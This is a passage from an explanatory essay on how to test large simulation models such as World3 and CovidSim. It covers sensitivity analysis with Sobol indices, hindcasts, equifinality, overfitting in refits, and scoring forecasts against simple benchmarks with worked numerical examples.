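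Vermeulen and De Jongh then changed several parameters together and found that changing only three of them by 10 per cent in 1975 prevented the population collapse. The capital equation from the first section may explain why. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, assumes plentiful resources, and takes World3's figure of 43 per cent for the share of output consumed. It also assumes that any extra consumption comes out of investment.

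| Change in 1975 | Growth of capital per year |
|---|---|
| None | +2.4% |
| 10% more capital needed per unit of output | +1.5% |
| Machinery wears out 10% sooner | +1.6% |
| Consumers take a 10% larger share of output | +1.0% |
| All three | −0.5% |

Seemingly small changes to three of World3's inputs stop industrial growth altogether, so the modelled economy doesn't exhaust its resources before the run ends in 2100. Critics took this as proof that the output was worthless, since it is doubtful that anyone knew the three numbers to within 10 per cent. A defender can fairly answer that the Meadows team had always said the world could avoid collapse by ending industrial growth, which is what these changes do. But if a model's forecast changes from collapse to survival within the margin of error of its inputs, it can be used to explore what growth might lead to, but not to predict which future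 to expect.

### Why that method misses interactions

Changing inputs singly can also make an important input look harmless. Suppose an infected person meets 6 people while infectious and has a 10 per cent chance of infecting each. The reproduction number is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the outbreak dies out. Now suppose that the true figures could be as high as 9 people and 15 per cent. The textbook formula for the share of people who eventually catch the disease gives:

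| | 10% chance of infection | 15% chance of infection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 contacts | 0% infected | 0% infected |
| 9 contacts | 0% infected | 47% infected |

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Starting from the top left corner, raising either input alone produces no epidemic, but when both are high, the reproduction number is 1.35 and almost half the population falls ill. A tester who raises one input at a time, restoring the first before raising the second, will therefore wrongly report that neither matters.

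Changing one input at a time leaves a larger share of the possible combinations untested as a model gains inputs. The possible combinations of ten inputs form a ten-dimensional box with the baseline at its centre. The statisticians Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni pointed out in 2010 that runs with one input changed always stay inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With ten inputs, that ball takes up only a quarter of 1 per cent of the box's volume.

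### Monte Carlo sampling and variance shares

A tester can cover the whole box with Monte Carlo sampling, by giving each input a probability distribution, meaning a range of values and how likely each one is. Thousands of times, the computer draws a random value for every input, runs the model and stores the result. The stored results show how uncertain the output is, given the uncertainty of the inputs.

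Random sampling also avoids the rapid growth in the number of runs that comes from trying every combination of inputs. The typical error in the estimated average is the standard deviation (the typical distance of a result from the average) divided by the square root of the number of runs. After 10,000 runs, it is 1 per cent of the standard deviation, however many inputs the model has.

The tester can then ask which inputs cause the spread. The usual tools are Sobol indices, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol. They split up the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The first-order index of an input is:

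*S = variance of the average output at each value of the input ÷ total variance of the output*

To measure an input's effect, the tester holds that input at one value, averages the output while all the other inputs vary, then repeats this for its other values. If the averages differ a lot, the input matters.

In the epidemic example, suppose the four combinations are equally likely. The outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 47 per cent, so their average is 11.75 and their variance is about 414. With 6 contacts the average output is 0, and with 9 contacts it is 23.5. The variance of those two averages is 11.75², or about 138, so the index for contacts is 138 ÷ 414, or one third. By symmetry, the index for the chance of infection is also one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction, which the earlier method missed.

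A second measure, the total index, counts an input's own effect and all its interactions:

*total S = 1 − (variance of the average output at each combination of the other inputs ÷ total variance)*

For contacts this gives 1 − ⅓ = ⅔, which is the input's own third plus the third it shares. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) explains that the first-order indices can never add up to more than 1, so a sum well below 1 means that interactions are strong. The modeller can leave an input with a total index near zero as it is, without spending money on measuring it better. The indices can change over a run. *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (2026) calculates them at a series of dates, which shows when each input matters.

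These methods suit models whose output is not simply proportional to their inputs. *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model* (2019) uses Sobol indices for a model of societal collapse for this reason. But the indices depend on the input ranges the tester chooses. If the range for contacts had been 6 to 7 instead of 6 to 9, the reproduction number would never have exceeded 1.05, and there would have been almost no epidemic.

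### One million runs of World3

World3 seems to have gone more than forty years without a full analysis of this kind. In *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) rewrote the 1974 version in C++, checked that it reproduced the published standard run, and then ran it a million times with randomly drawn inputs. (Ashley Heath of the University of Wollongong is not the Heath who surveyed agent-based models.)

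The standard deviation of world population reaches about 1.5 billion, and in 2030 the middle 90 per cent of runs cover a range of 3.76 billion people. Heath and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the 1970 population to get a normalised figure of 0.43, so this does not mean that a forecast for 2070 is typically off by 43 per cent. The standard deviation is about a fifth of the standard run's peak population of about 7 billion. When also normalised by 1970 values, the standard deviation reaches 0.54 for industrial output per person and 3.6 for persistent pollution.

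The shape of the curves changed much less. More than 95 per cent of the runs had nearly the same form as the standard run, with growth followed by decline. In a sample of 100 runs, population rose slowly to 2100 in two runs and stayed low throughout in one. Heath and colleagues conclude that the exact numbers may be of little practical use but that the model's behaviour is still of interest. The Meadows team had said roughly the same in 1972.

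The result is less reassuring than it looks because, as Heath and colleagues acknowledge, the spreads of many inputs were arbitrary. Where the 1974 book offered enough data, they calculated the standard deviation from it. Otherwise they assigned 15 to 20 per cent to numbers that rested on intuition or a single source, and less to numbers with more sources. A standard deviation of 20 per cent implies far more certainty about the numbers that the Meadows team called "pure guesses" than the team had.

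For each run, the computer also drew one random number per table function and shifted all the points on its curve up or down together, so the curve kept roughly its original form. The curve for the cost of extracting resources therefore always kept the steep climb that brings down industry in the standard run, and the million runs did not test whether that climb is real.

Finally, Heath and colleagues assumed that the errors in different inputs were independent. This helps explain why the collapse in their results was so much harder to avert than the one in Vermeulen and De Jongh's. Suppose each of the three capital parameters has a standard deviation of 10 per cent. Each then has about a 16 per cent chance of being off by at least that much in a given direction. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are is 16 per cent cubed, or about 0.4 per cent, so the combination that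 prevents collapse rarely occurs.

If one underlying mistake pushed all three in that direction together, the chance could be as high as 16 per cent. Related errors can also make the combination rarer. Statisticians usually estimate the stock of machinery by adding up past investment and subtracting what has worn out. If they assume too short a lifetime, their estimates of the stock and of capital per unit of output will be too low. Correcting that mistake would raise both the lifetime and the capital per unit, but the combination needs a shorter lifetime and more capital per unit. Without evidence on how the errors are related, nobody can say how probable the averted collapse is. The "more than 95 per cent" depends on the assigned spreads and is not a probability for the real world.

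### CovidSim's 940 inputs

The researchers from Amsterdam, London and Poznań who had reproduced Report 9 then tested CovidSim's sensitivity, and published the results in 2021. They counted 940 input parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, had no effect on the COVID-19 runs. With advice from the Imperial team, they varied 60 in exploratory rounds. For the final analysis they kept the 19 that had made a noticeable difference. They gave each parameter a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely.

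They ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In both, the government isolates cases, quarantines their households, and switches school closures and general social distancing on and off according to the number of new intensive-care patients. In the stricter scenario, the reproduction number is 2.4 and the closures and distancing switch on at 60 new intensive-care patients a week. In the looser one, the reproduction number is 2.6 and they switch on at 400.

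Three of the 19 inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one. They were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), how well social distancing works, and how long it takes to start isolating cases. The latent period mattered most in the first weeks. The results therefore depended heavily on how people and officials would behave, which was hard to know in March 2020. Interactions between inputs contributed no more than 10 to 20 per cent, much less than in the invented example above.

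To measure how uncertainty grows inside the model, the researchers divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its average. This ratio averaged about 20 per cent for the inputs. For predicted deaths it was 61 per cent in the stricter scenario and 39 per cent in the looser one, so the model multiplied the uncertainty by about three and two respectively. They summarise this as "up to 300%", meaning a factor of three. Exponential growth is one reason to expect this. If each infected person infects 10 per cent more people than expected, there are 2.6 times as many new cases in the tenth round of infection.

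For the stricter scenario, Report 9 gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths. The 3,000 runs averaged almost twice that, and a few gave five or six times as many. In the looser scenario, one run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible inputs reached that number in under 200. A minister who sees only one curve cannot know how widely the results vary. The researchers recommended reporting a range, as weather forecasters do.

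Even this range is too narrow, because it applies to a fixed reproduction number and policy. The difference between the two scenarios was also large.

### When the result is stable only because the equations are

A result that holds for every set of inputs tested may reflect the real world, or it may follow from equations that nobody varied. For example, if a model assumes that population grows by a fixed percentage each year, population will rise in every run for any percentage between 0.1 and 10. The result is stable only because the equation can't produce a fall at any of these rates.

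World3 is more complicated, but the same doubt applies. It has no separate sector for renewable resources, and Heath and colleagues point out that this makes some kind of collapse nearly certain whatever the parameters. They think such simplifications could cause larger errors than wrong parameter values do. For example, the Sussex group added continuous technical progress, which no change to the existing parameters could reproduce. Hayes went through the model's 150 equations one at a time and reported that this had not increased his confidence in its predictions.

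A tester can check an equation by replacing it with a reasonable alternative and running the model again, or can build a different kind of model of the same thing. Researchers took the second approach with the other epidemic model that shaped British policy, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and showed that a quite different model can mirror its output. Such agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two models' main assumptions differ. Two epidemic models that leave out voluntary caution, for example, will both overestimate deaths.

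Sensitivity alone is also weak evidence of whether a model is right. Weather models respond strongly to tiny changes in starting values and still forecast tomorrow's weather well, while a model that always gives the same answer may always be wrong. In the CovidSim study, neither scenario's range captured the recorded British deaths well, despite thousands of runs and a threefold growth in uncertainty.

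Data can also settle questions that varying the inputs leaves open. On the illustrative figures above, Vermeulen and De Jongh's three changes avert the collapse by halting industrial growth in 1975. Industry did not stop growing then, so the world did not follow that path, whatever the true values of the three parameters were. Heath and colleagues estimated industrial output per person from world income and found that it has stayed close to the standard run since 1970 and has lately risen above it.

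## Running the model against the past

A hindcast is a run of the model over a past period, which the tester compares with what people recorded at the time. For a model whose forecasts reach to 2100, it is the only quick test against real events. Its value depends on which part of the past the modeller had already used to build or check the model. Hecox describes how Forrester checked the relationships in World2 by running it from 1900 to 1970 and making sure that it followed the historical pattern. Those seventy years could not then serve as a later test of the model.

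### Starting earlier and running backward

Cole and Curnow (1973), two members of the Sussex group, ran the models over years that Forrester had not used, and discussed the results in *An evaluation of the world models* and in *Nature*. According to eoinaldo, their backward runs produced an unrealistic past, and starting in 1850 instead of 1900 produced a collapse in 1970. The technology writer Kevin Kelly later made a similar point, that starting in 1600 or 1800 leads to a collapse about a century later. No such collapse happened, so the critics thought the models had failed.

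Backward runs are a poor test because they magnify small errors, so even a correct model can produce an absurd past. World3, for example, assumes that people take about 20 years to notice a change in life expectancy. In a simple version, their estimate moves one-twentieth of the way towards the true figure each year. If a forward run starts in 1900 with an estimate that is ten years too high, the error shrinks to about four months by 1970. In a backward run, an error of about four months in 1970 grows to ten years by 1900.

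Starting the model earlier avoids this problem, but the tester has to choose the right starting values. The equations of World2's standard run contain no dates, so if someone starts the run in 1850 with the values for 1900, every event happens fifty years sooner. Population in Forrester's run peaks around 2020, so it would peak around 1970, which is when the collapse comes in eoinaldo's account. If Cole and Curnow kept the 1900 values, their result follows from the arithmetic and is little evidence about the model. A fair test would start with the smaller population and far smaller industry of 1850.

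Even with the right starting values, an early run takes World3 beyond what its makers built it to model. Donella Meadows acknowledged that it could not "take the world from the Industrial Revolution to whatever follows next". This is a reasonable limit for a model of industrial growth, but it also limits the forecast, because World3's equations will stop describing the world economy if it changes as deeply in the twenty-first century as it did in the nineteenth.

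### Which years can test a model

A proper hindcast divides the past in two. The modeller adjusts the parameters to fit the calibration data and keeps the rest, the held-out data, for the test. The steps are simple:

1. Choose a cut-off date before fitting anything.
2. Adjust the parameters using only data from before that date.
3. Fix every number and run the model past the cut-off.
4. Compare the run with the later data once.

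If the model matches the held-out data poorly and the modeller adjusts the parameters again, those data have become calibration data. Oreskes and colleagues criticised this habit among groundwater modellers.

Modelers should split the data by date, fitting the model to earlier years and testing it on later ones. A model fitted to the even years and tested on the odd ones will almost always pass, because world population in 1985, for example, is very close to the average of 1984 and 1986. Passing that test shows that the model can fill small gaps in a smooth curve, but not that it can forecast.

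In *Physics based economic forecasting and hindcasting*, the atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett (2014) presents a model of the world economy based on physical principles. He started it with data from the 1950s, ran it to the first decade of this century, and found that it reproduced the growth of output and energy use far better than an assumption that earlier trends would persist. Matching these later years is stronger evidence than matching the years used to fit the model. But when Garrett devised the theory, he already knew how the economy had grown by 2010. A modeller who knows the outcome may unconsciously choose equations that reproduce it, and only testing against data from after publication removes this risk entirely.

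### Thirty years of new data

World3 has had a genuine test by that standard. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), Graham Turner of the Australian research agency CSIRO compared three published scenarios with thirty years of data that the Meadows team could not have seen. The scenarios were the standard run, "comprehensive technology" and "stabilized world". Turner left out the years 1900 to 1970 because the team had used them to calibrate the model.

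To measure the gap between a run and the data, Turner used the normalised root mean square deviation:

*NRMSD = √(average of (model − data)²) ÷ average of the data*

Suppose the recorded values are 100, 110 and 120 and the model gives 100, 115 and 130. The gaps are 0, 5 and 10, and the average of their squares is about 41.7. The square root of that is 6.5, which is 5.9 per cent of the average recorded value, 110. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, and dividing by the average lets us compare errors in quantities with different units.

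For every variable except the death rate, the standard run had an NRMSD below 20 per cent. Its food per person in 2000 was within about 5 per cent of the recorded value, and its industrial output per person was within 15 per cent. The other two scenarios generally had far too much food and too many services per person. Turner concluded that the world was following the standard run, and he reached the same conclusion in his 2012 and 2014 updates. Scientific American's *Apocalypse Soon* reports that the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had independently found the same.

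Turner's result is a success for a model from 1972, but a smaller one than it looks. He scaled most of the data to equal the model's value in 1970, so he tested each variable's growth and not its level. The excellent match for population hides two errors. Birth and death rates both fell faster than in the standard run, but the errors cancelled out because population growth depends only on the difference between the two rates. Foresight Institute's *acolytes of neo malthusian apocalypticism* objects that simply continuing past population growth would have matched the data just as well.

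Some variables had no good data. World3's services are mainly health and education, and Turner used literacy and electricity use per person as proxies for them. By 2000 the two proxies differed by about 20 per cent. The standard run was close to the electricity figures and well above the literacy figures, so how well it matched reality on services depends on which proxy is used.

Turner's main argument was that World3's parts are so closely linked that a serious flaw in one would spread to the others and spoil the match with the data. The argument is weak for the links that cause the collapse, because they were hardly active between 1970 and 2000. World3's extraction costs barely rise until nearly half of the resources are gone, and Turner estimated that between 76 and 91 per cent of the world's fossil fuels were left in 2000. Pollution, the other cause of collapse, was reducing life expectancy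 in the model by only about 0.2 per cent. The curves for extraction costs and pollution damage could have been badly wrong without visibly affecting the results.

Turner pointed out that every scenario in the book still shows growth in 2000, contrary to critics who said it had predicted a collapse by then. For the same reason, his own test confirms only the growth, which few people doubted, though he thought the match gave "considerable but not complete confirmation" of overshoot and collapse.

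### The same past with different futures

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz observed that the world models of the 1970s all had to reproduce roughly the same recent history, but their projections ranged from mass starvation to universal prosperity (Keyfitz, in *Understanding World Models*). Modellers use the term equifinality when different parameter values or equations fit the same record about equally well.

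Two simplified economies based on the capital equation from the first section provide an example. Both use the same illustrative values as before (30 per cent of output invested, three units of capital per unit of yearly output, machinery that lasts 14 years) and World3's curve for extraction costs. In both, resource use rises in step with the number of factories. They differ only in the size of their resource stock. At the 1970 rate of use, the small-stock economy has enough for 250 years and the large-stock economy has enough for 1,000 years.

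| Year | Factories in the small-stock economy (1970 = 1) | Factories in the large-stock economy (1970 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1990 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2010 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2020 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2030 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 2040 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 2050 | 2.9 | 6.6 |

The two curves are identical until 2021, when the small-stock economy has used up 40 per cent of its resources and extraction costs begin to climb. Its industry peaks around 2036 and has lost almost a third of its factories by 2050, while the large-stock economy is still growing at its old rate. No one could choose between them using fifty years of perfect data on industrial output from before 2021, because both would have exactly the same NRMSD.

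Data on resource use do not settle which of the two model economies is closer to the real one. By 2000 the small-stock economy has used 17 per cent of its 1970 stock and the large-stock economy 4 per cent. Turner's low and high estimates for fossil fuels imply that the real world had used between 5 and 13 per cent. That range is too wide to decide between the two, and it excludes metals.

More calibration does not solve this problem. The hydrologist Keith Beven, who helped make modellers aware of equifinality, advises them to keep every parameter set that fits the record acceptably and to forecast with all of them. Here that would mean publishing both columns of the table. A modeller who publishes only the best-fitting run hides that the record allows both.

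### Four scenarios that are hard to tell apart

The best-known recent comparison found that a different scenario fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from World3-03, the 2004 revision:

- BAU, the standard run, in which industry runs short of resources;
- BAU2, with twice the resources, in which pollution causes the collapse;
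- CT (comprehensive technology), which adds very rapid technical progress to BAU2 and ends in a moderate decline;
- SW (stabilized world), which adds smaller families and deliberate limits on industrial output from 2002, and avoids a decline.

Herrington applied three measures. The error in value is the gap between the model and the data in the latest year, divided by the observed value. The error in the rate of change is the same calculation for the change over the last five years. The third measure is the normalised root mean square deviation (NRMSD), calculated at five-year intervals, in most cases from 1990. The tolerances were 20 per cent for the value and the NRMSD, and 50 per cent for the rate of change.

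For each variable, Herrington then identified the closest scenario, considering only those that met the tolerances for at least one data series. BAU was closest for 4 variables, BAU2 for 6, CT for 7 and SW for 3. These counts add up to more than ten because scenarios often tied. For two variables no scenario qualified. Herrington concluded that BAU2 and CT fitted best, that growth would therefore probably stop within about a decade, and that a collapse might follow.

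The ties are the most important result. The table shows the error in value for four of the variables. Welfare is measured by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. The ecological footprint is the area of land and sea needed to supply what people use and to absorb their carbon dioxide.

| Variable | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
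| Population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Food per person | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
| Human welfare | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Ecological footprint | +15% | +19% | +18% | +13% |

Every number in the table is within the tolerance of 20 per cent. SW assumes that in 2002 the world began to limit industrial output and most couples began to want small families. No such change took place, but SW still comes closest to the data on food and the footprint. A test that cannot reject a scenario with false assumptions gives little support to the others. Herrington acknowledged that BAU2 and CT in particular had hardly diverged by 2020.

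The rate of change therefore often determined which scenario fitted best, and it is a very unstable measure. If the recorded value rises from 100 to 101 while the model rises from 100 to 102, the model is only about 1 per cent too high, but its rate of change is 100 per cent off. For the ecological footprint, the errors Herrington calculated for the rate of change ranged from 247 to 940 per cent.

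Small decisions could also change the ranking. For industrial output, Herrington relaxed the rule and accepted a rate of change that missed by just over 60 per cent. For welfare, she excluded a scenario that missed by 62 per cent, so only CT got the point. If she had relaxed the rule for welfare too, BAU2 would probably have tied with CT.

The data were not fully independent of the model either. The Meadows team had recalibrated World3 with two more decades of data for its 1992 book, changing seven parameters, and added welfare and the footprint in 2004. The model's curves are therefore forecasts only after 1990, or after about 2000 for the two newer variables. That leaves roughly 25 to 30 years for a fair test of most variables and 15 to 20 for the two newer ones.

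Herrington also scaled many of the data series to equal the model's value in 1990, so the gap in that year is zero. The scaling matters most for the footprint, where Herrington multiplied the recorded figures by 1.17 because the organisation that publishes them had revised its method since the team calibrated the model. The correction is reasonable if the revision explains the whole difference. Without it, all four scenarios would be between 32 and 39 per cent too high and would fail.

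Finally, the NRMSD is a weak test for variables that change slowly. If a welfare index rose steadily from 0.60 to 0.72 over 25 years, a forecast that it would stay at 0.60 would have an NRMSD of about 11 per cent, well within the tolerance. Neither Turner nor Herrington compared World3 with a simple forecast like this.

The study began as *Update to Limits to Growth*, a Harvard master's thesis that Turner supervised, published under a different surname as Branderhorst (2020). Branderhorst had expected BAU to fit best but reported that the data did not support this, and warned that a few more years of data could cancel or even reverse the ranking. That warning deserved as much attention as the headline result, and it applies to Turner's ranking too.

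### Refitting the model

In 2023, Nebel and three colleagues at the Cologne Institute for Renewable Energy looked for the parameter values that would make World3-03 best fit the last fifty years. They varied 35 parameters, starting from the BAU2 values, and measured the fit against eight data series. In each round, a program tried 60 values for each parameter, at first between half and one and a half times the default. It then kept the set with the lowest error and started the next round from there.

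The error was a weighted average of the eight NRMSDs, with lower weights for less reliable data. For industrial output, food, pollution, resources and services, the team compared yearly rates of change because the model and the data use different units. This is why some of the errors are so large.

| Series | Weight | Error in BAU | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
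| Industrial output | 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | 0.7 | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Nonrenewable resources | 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.7 | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.7 | 0.462 | 0.343 |
| Total, as published | | 0.3318 | 0.2719 |

The total error fell by 18 per cent, but the fit worsened for food, resources and welfare, and the error for welfare doubled. Using the team's weights, about 85 per cent of the gains came from industrial output, pollution and services, three of the four series that the team trusted least.

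Any search of this kind will lower the total error, because it keeps only changes that do so. How far the error can fall depends on how many numbers the search may adjust and how much information the data contain. Turner noted that such series follow gently bending curves, each of which three numbers can describe: its starting level, slope and bend. Eight series therefore contain roughly 24 numbers' worth of information, and the search could adjust 35. With this much freedom, a modeller can fit chance features of the record, including data errors, as well as its causes. This is called overfitting, and it improves the match with the fitted years but can make forecasts worse.

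### When a better fit is a warning

The fitted values themselves may show that something is wrong. In the refitted model, labour force participation, the share of working-age people in the workforce, rises from 0.75 to 1.02, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. The search settled on this value because it reduced the error, probably by compensating for a fault elsewhere in the model.

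The refit raises the delay before pollution does harm from 20 years to 116 in the team's table, although the text gives 111.8. Either figure is more than twice the length of the fifty-year record, so the data cannot have shown a complete delay. The team used carbon dioxide in the air to represent all pollution and suspected that this choice had shifted the curve. Carbon dioxide can build up for a very long time, whereas World3's pollution variable represents a mixture of poisons that nature breaks down. The refit also moves the pollution peak about fifty years later, so the date of the modelled pollution crisis may depend on using carbon dioxide as the measure.

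One of the most striking changes the team reported is probably a mistake in the table. It lists the average lifetime of machinery as rising from 2 years to 15.24, but the standard value in the 1974 equations is 14 years. With a lifetime of 2 years and the illustrative values used earlier, industrial capital would shrink by about 40 per cent a year, so it could not have grown in the original run. If the real starting value was 14, the lifetime changed by only 9 per cent.

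A search that changes one parameter at a time can also miss a better combination that requires changing several at once. The team therefore repeated the search from different starting points. Starting with half the usual stock of resources, the search returned to almost the original stock. Starting with twice the usual stock, it settled somewhere between BAU and BAU2, with a slightly lower total error than from the standard start. Different sets of parameters fitted about equally well, another example of equifinality.

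All these refitted runs still ended in overshoot and collapse, which is evidence that the pattern survives changes to the 35 parameters. The team took it as evidence that the pattern is robust, but the searches, like Heath and colleagues' million runs, left the steep climb in extraction costs in place, and the fifty years of data reach only the beginning of that climb. In the worked example above, too, every resource stock eventually leads to the same kind of decline, and the record does not show whether it begins in 2036 or several decades later.

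The refitted model has also not been tested on held-out data, because the team used all the data for fitting. Its error of 0.2719 therefore measures how well it reproduces the data it was fitted to. The team could have fitted the parameters to the years from 1970 to 2000 and then run the model to 2020. A smaller error than the original model's over those last twenty years would have given some reason to trust the new parameters, while a larger one would have revealed overfitting.

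Readers still took the refit for a better forecast. An article in Resilience quotes the investment strategist Joachim Klement, who took comfort from "the accuracy of the original model" and treated the difference between the old and new runs as a measure of progress. Nebel's team was more careful in warning that the equations hold only while the curves are rising, but it also wrote that the collapse would occur between 2024 and 2030.

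The refit and Herrington's study both used World3-03 and many of the same data sources, but they disagree on whether BAU or BAU2 is closer to the present. By the Cologne team's measure, BAU fits slightly better, with a total error of 0.3318 against 0.3474 for BAU2, while Herrington found BAU2 closer. Each result depends on the choice of series, weights and years, and the scenarios are so close together that changing any of these can reverse the order.

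### The newest runs

*50+ years of World Models*, by Ugo Bardi, compares five standard runs of World3, from the 1972 original to recent ones, including the Cologne refit and a later calculation by Warm. All five end in collapse, but at different times. The population peak has moved from about 2050 in the 1972 run to about 2030 in the latest, while the pollution peak has moved to the end of the century or beyond. Bardi adds a population projection by Chris Bystroff, based on different assumptions, which also ends in collapse.

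Agreement between these five runs adds little to the evidence, because they all use the same equations. Each refit also isn't a new test of the previous one, because the new data were used to adjust the parameters before anyone could compare those data with the old forecast. Pasqualino and colleagues recalibrated World3-03 in 2015 and found that the world had invested more in cleaner production, higher crop yields and services than BAU2 assumes. This difference could matter, but Herrington notes that they did not run their version forward to see whether it avoided the collapse.

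Bardi concedes that collapse is built into World3, but says the objection "cuts both ways". The United Nations' population projections show at most a slow decline because they leave out the resource shortages and pollution that could cause a collapse. He is right that both models reflect their makers' assumptions. Both also fit the smooth growth of the past, so a hindcast of population cannot distinguish between them.

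A more useful hindcast would compare data with the parts of World3 that are supposed to cause the collapse. Testers could, for example, track the share of industrial capital that goes to mining and energy. If that share stayed flat long after it had begun to climb in the standard run, that would count against the run even if its population curve still matched the data. A rise at about the time the run predicts would be better evidence for the model than another thirty years of growth that matched its curves.

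## Scoring forecasts against simple rivals

A forecast error means little until we know how well we could have forecast without a model. *The Limits to Growth* expected about 7 billion people in 2000, nearly a billion too many. In 1970 the world had about 3.7 billion people and was gaining 78 million a year. Adding 78 million every year gives 6 billion, almost exactly right. Continuing the 1970 growth rate of 2.1 per cent gives 6.9 billion, about the same error as the book's. Forecasters call such simple rules benchmarks. Testers have to choose the benchmark before comparing it with the outcome, because if they try enough simple rules, they will always find one that beats the model.

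### Models that lost to "no change"

Economists learned the value of benchmarks from a test of Lawrence Klein's model of the American economy. Klein had fitted the model mostly to data from between the world wars. In a study published in 1951, Carl Christ revised it, refitted it with data up to 1947 and used it to predict 1948. He compared its errors with those of two rules that involve no economics: one was that next year's value would equal this year's, and the other was that it would change by the same amount as it had over the past year. On the whole, the model predicted no better than the rules.

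Milton Friedman, who commented on the paper, explained that nobody was proposing the rules as a serious way to forecast. They are a baseline, and a model deserves credit only for what it adds to them. Friedman expected more models like Klein's to fail too, and wanted economists to study smaller parts of the economy first. Defenders of the model answered that a government cannot use a "no change" rule to predict the effects of a tax cut. That is true, but it does not show that the model can predict them. The test also covered only one year, so economists could reasonably keep building such models, and they did. In 1972 Charles Nelson compared a much larger model, built by the Federal Reserve and two universities, with equations that predict each quantity only from its own past. The simple equations generally forecast better.

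The most famous case of economic models failing to beat a simple rival is a 1983 study by Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff, which tested the leading theories of exchange rates on the dollar's value against the pound, the mark and the yen. They fitted each model to data from 1973 onward, forecast one, six and twelve months ahead, then moved forward a month and repeated this until 1981. They also gave the models an unfair advantage by supplying the actual future values of inputs such as interest rates and the money supply. No model reliably beat the simple forecast that the exchange rate would not change.

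Many economists concluded that the theories were useless for forecasting, and "no change" became the standard rival for any new exchange-rate model. Some later models beat it over horizons of several years, but other studies found that those successes depended on the currency and period. In 2005 Charles Engel and Kenneth West argued that even a correct theory might lose, because if traders care enough about the distant future, today's rate already reflects nearly everything they can foresee. The theory then implies that the next change is almost unpredictable. Losing to a benchmark therefore doesn't prove a theory false, though it does show that the theory won't help someone who needs a forecast.

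### How to score a forecast

Christ, Meese and Rogoff scored single-number forecasts. Forecasts that include their own uncertainty need other measures. The simplest is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If a forecaster gives a hundred 95 per cent intervals, about 95 of them should contain the outcome. But a forecaster can get high coverage just by making the intervals very wide, for example by always predicting that an epidemic will kill between zero people and the whole population.

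For events that either happen or don't, forecasters often use the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

*Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²*

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Statisticians call this score proper because nobody can expect to improve it by stating something other than their real belief. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent, saying so gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while saying 90 per cent gives 0.25 and claiming certainty gives 0.30.

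The interval score does the same for a range:

*interval score = (u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)*

Here *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and *α* is the chance that the outcome lies outside it. Lower scores are better. A wider interval raises the score, and a miss raises it much more. For an 80 per cent interval *α* is 0.2, so each unit of a miss adds ten points. The table compares two such intervals.

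| Outcome | Score of the interval 100 to 200 | Score of the interval 80 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 220 |
| 250 | 100 + 10 × 50 = 600 | 220 |

If the outcome is 250, the wide interval scores much better. But if the narrow interval contains the outcome four times in five and misses by 50 the rest of the time, its average score is 200, which beats the wide interval's 220. One outcome cannot show which forecaster is better, so testers need to average over many forecasts. Epidemic forecasters can produce thousands in a year, whereas World3 produced one slowly changing curve for each variable.

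Forecasters who give several intervals, such as 50, 80 and 95 per cent, can combine the interval scores into a weighted interval score (WIS). The WIS multiplies each interval score by *α* ÷ 2, so that the heavy penalties on the widest intervals don't dominate, and averages the results with the error of the median forecast. Dividing a model's WIS by that of a benchmark gives a relative WIS, and a value below 1 means the model beat the benchmark.

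### Four models of deaths in New York

In spring 2020, US officials relied heavily on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. The best known came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. In *A Case Study in Model Failure*, Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020) checked the IHME model and three others against daily deaths in New York State from 25 March to 5 June. The others came from the data scientist Youyang Gu, the University of Texas at Austin and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each model gave 95 per cent intervals, so about 5 per cent of daily counts should have fallen outside them.

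| Model | Forecasts made | Daily death counts outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME, first version | 24–31 March | 45.7% |
| IHME, second version | 3 April–3 May | 26.0% |
| IHME, third version | From 4 May | 47.4% |
| Youyang Gu | From 2 April | 31.1% |
| University of Texas | From 14 April | 14.6% one day ahead, 67.5% fourteen days ahead |
| Los Alamos | From 16 April | 40.0% one day ahead, 9.1% fourteen days ahead |

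The second IHME version did better mainly because its intervals were very wide, some spanning about 2,000 deaths a day. The Los Alamos model came closest to having well-calibrated intervals overall, but it started too late to influence the first big decisions. It did worse at forecasting the next day than two weeks ahead, probably because offices report deaths late and in batches, so daily counts can jump for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. The five data sources Chin and colleagues examined often disagreed, and one recorded a negative number of deaths on 19 April.

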